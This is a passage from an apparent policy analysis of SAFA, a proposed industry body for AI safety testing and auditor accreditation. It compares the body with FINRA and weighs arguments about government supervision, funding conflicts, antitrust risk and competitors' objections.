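The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that insiders questioned its technical expertise. CAISI has been unstable. Kahn reported in July that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. But if an industry body took over testing because CAISI was weak, the government would have less reason to strengthen it.

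Judging by the names under discussion, the companies seem to have wanted a body with some standing of its own. Candidates for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes would have a conflict of interest if SAFA had to decide whether to accredit METR. She could step aside for that decision, but such conflicts would be common in a field with so few experts.

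By early December 2026, none of the three companies was known to have announced SAFA's launch, and no major news outlet was known to have reported one. A news aggregator's claim in October that SAFA had formally launched remains unconfirmed. The September reports are therefore good evidence of what the companies were discussing, but weaker evidence of what they will build, because the final charter could omit tasks that the working group planned.

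Other arrangements have moved faster. In November Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google, signed the Paris call, a declaration in which companies accept some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 3 December officials met the six signatories of the White House accord, including SAFA's three planners. The signatories promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and repeated their promise to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports a White House statement. If the signatories keep to those dates, the auditors will probably start work before SAFA can accredit them or give them a common standard.

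### How FINRA works

The planners modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses the people who work for them and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA resembles a larger and richer version of the Forum, except that federal law gives it powers that no trade association has.

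By law, a brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. Its examiners visit member firms and choose what to look at. They can demand records and sworn testimony, and FINRA can expel a firm that refuses. It can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry, and it publishes its disciplinary decisions.

The SEC in turn supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, it can inspect FINRA, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

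| | The Forum | SAFA as reported in September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | The Forum appoints no examiners | SAFA would accredit auditors; nobody has reported who would choose among them | FINRA assigns its own staff |
| What gives the right of entry? | Nothing | Apparently only the companies' agreement | Federal law, through compulsory membership |
| What may the examiner see? | What a member chooses to provide | Not reported | Records the examiners ask for, and testimony from staff |
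| Who receives the findings? | There are no inspection findings | Not reported, though SAFA would write rules for incident reports | FINRA, with access for the SEC; the public sees disciplinary decisions |
| What follows a failure? | No published penalty | Nobody has set out any enforcement powers | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC |

FINRA meets the definition of external inspection even though the industry pays for it, because no firm can choose its examiner or refuse to let one in. SAFA might one day meet it too, but the reports omit most of the details that would decide this.

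FINRA also has serious critics. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but gave the label to no firm in the first year. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that handle securities cases and counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

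Bennett's point would matter even more in AI, where a few weeks can be worth a great deal. Suppose a company could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and launching early, and that the regulator would catch it one time in three. The smallest fine that would remove the profit on average is:

$300 million ÷ ⅓ = $900 million

A private body that depends on the same company for its budget would find it hard to impose such a fine, and without a law behind it the company could leave instead of paying.

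### What a government supervisor adds

The most obvious loss without a supervisor is the power to make companies take part. SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though 李 reports that its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how, since a private body cannot make a company that has never joined submit its models unless customers, insurers or a government refuse to deal with companies that stay outside.

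A supervisor also gives people somewhere to complain. An investor who thinks FINRA is too lenient can take the matter to the SEC or Congress, and a broker who thinks it is unfair can appeal. If SAFA accredited a careless auditor or rejected a good one, the only appeal might be to SAFA itself.

Supervision also provides some protection from competition law. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their direct lines to firms run by Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, and refused to tell him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for Silver under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that particular decision. If SAFA punished or excluded an AI developer, it too would have no regulator's review to cite in its defense.

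The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Competitors can usually agree on test methods without much risk, especially if others may take part, and the three companies may well need no formal exemption for shared tests. A 2004 law limits the damages that some standards organisations face, provided that they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, however, and a body run by three market leaders might not meet the conditions. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis wanted his body to be able to arrange, would be much riskier. Three leading sellers who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, whatever their motive, and their lawyers would probably want a formal exemption first.

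### The arguments over an industry body

The best arguments for SAFA are speed and expertise. Three companies can agree on a charter in months, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. Google argues that a private body could pay market salaries, and Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money, partly because large-scale testing needs so much computing power.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept much of this in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. All three agree that much of the scarce talent now works for companies, but they note that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. A body that hurried to certify models might therefore certify something it could not measure. They suggest that it approve a company's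 processes and continuous monitoring instead of giving a model a pass on a particular day, and that it admit its early results are provisional.

Nguyen and colleagues are more worried about who funds the standards body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. A standards body funded by AI companies could face similar pressure. Public governors, like those on FINRA's board, are one safeguard, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that even public representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would let industry fund shared testing tools, but not the people who define what "safe" means.

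They also propose a multi-year agreement in which companies would promise both funding and access to their models, including models used only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This is the most useful suggestion for SAFA as it stands, because a contract can create a right of access without action by Congress. A company could still break the contract, but people would notice.

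Competitors have a different complaint. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to his rivals writing them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which includes independent testing and common technical standards, so he doesn't seem to be objecting just to avoid scrutiny. Axios notes that large companies already have the lawyers and security staff that certification would require, while start-ups would have to pay for them.

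SAFA would assess only the most capable models, which few small companies build. That helps small companies only if the threshold is fair, and SAFA would set it. Companies left out of the first round would avoid the cost of testing, but they might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Board seats for independent experts and the open-source community, which Hassabis proposed for his version, would address this better than a promise to be fair.

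Meta's objection goes further. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. This makes it clear whom to blame and lets companies try different methods. But it leaves outsiders without a common measure for comparing companies, and much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who never chose the product. Meta has agreed to hire an external auditor under the White House accord, so it evidently objects more to a common body than to outside checks in general.

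A voluntary body might also take the place of a law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary on similar proposals that AI executives made at the G7 summit in June, argues that a standard nobody enforces is only a suggestion. Its counterexample is Basel III, the capital rules for banks that an international committee wrote and national regulators then enforced. Google and Meta give money to Brookings, which makes its criticism of the companies a little more credible.

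Basel III also suggests a reply, because it shows that standards and laws can reinforce each other. Auditors need standards to audit against, and ARI counts three states that have already passed laws on safety frameworks. SAFA would make the laws work better if those states adopted good SAFA standards, or if the federal government used them when it licensed auditors. It would make them work less well if companies told legislators that accredited private auditors had made public ones unnecessary.

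### Three readings of the plan

The Forum may have contributed a good deal to the plan for SAFA, but there is little evidence that it did. It wrote about outside testing in 2025 and incident reporting in May 2026, and it had called for accreditation of assessors before anyone proposed SAFA. Staff from the three companies had also worked together in the Forum for three years, which probably made it easier for them to talk. But OpenAI traced the plan to Hassabis's essay, not to the Forum, and Google gave the Forum's guidelines only a small place in its scheme.

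The plan fits better with the view that the Forum was too weak for the job. The Forum takes positions where its members agree, and the head of Meta, which was on its last published list of members, rejects common standards. Its directors all come from member companies, so it would have needed a new board before outsiders could trust it to accredit auditors. The three founders behind the plan evidently preferred starting again to reforming it. Meta's opposition is not the whole explanation, though. Microsoft is not among the reported planners either, even though Kahn reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea.

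Starting a second body doesn't have to mean that the first one failed. American brokers have a trade association, SIFMA, as well as FINRA, and nuclear utilities have the Nuclear Energy Institute as well as INPO. It makes sense to separate the organisation that represents companies from the one that judges them. If that was the founders' reasoning, they thought the Forum was the wrong kind of body to judge companies. This explanation is less critical of the Forum's staff, but it leads to the same conclusion about the Forum's limits.

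The least generous reading is that SAFA will postpone inspection again. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies really solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes answer worries about risk by creating a new institution. This is one anonymous opinion, but from someone who had seen an earlier attempt. Some evidence counts against this reading. Google, Hassabis and Amodei had all proposed a role for government, and OpenAI supported the audits in the FRONTIER Act in the same month the SAFA plan became public.

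The White House's conduct is more worrying than the companies' statements. It told the companies to agree among themselves first, which made public action depend on a private agreement, and it could later treat that agreement as enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw this danger in July, when he responded to Hassabis by asking for a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, with independent audits to check whether companies had met them. SAFA's founders could write a date for that change into its charter, but only a government could make the rules mandatory.
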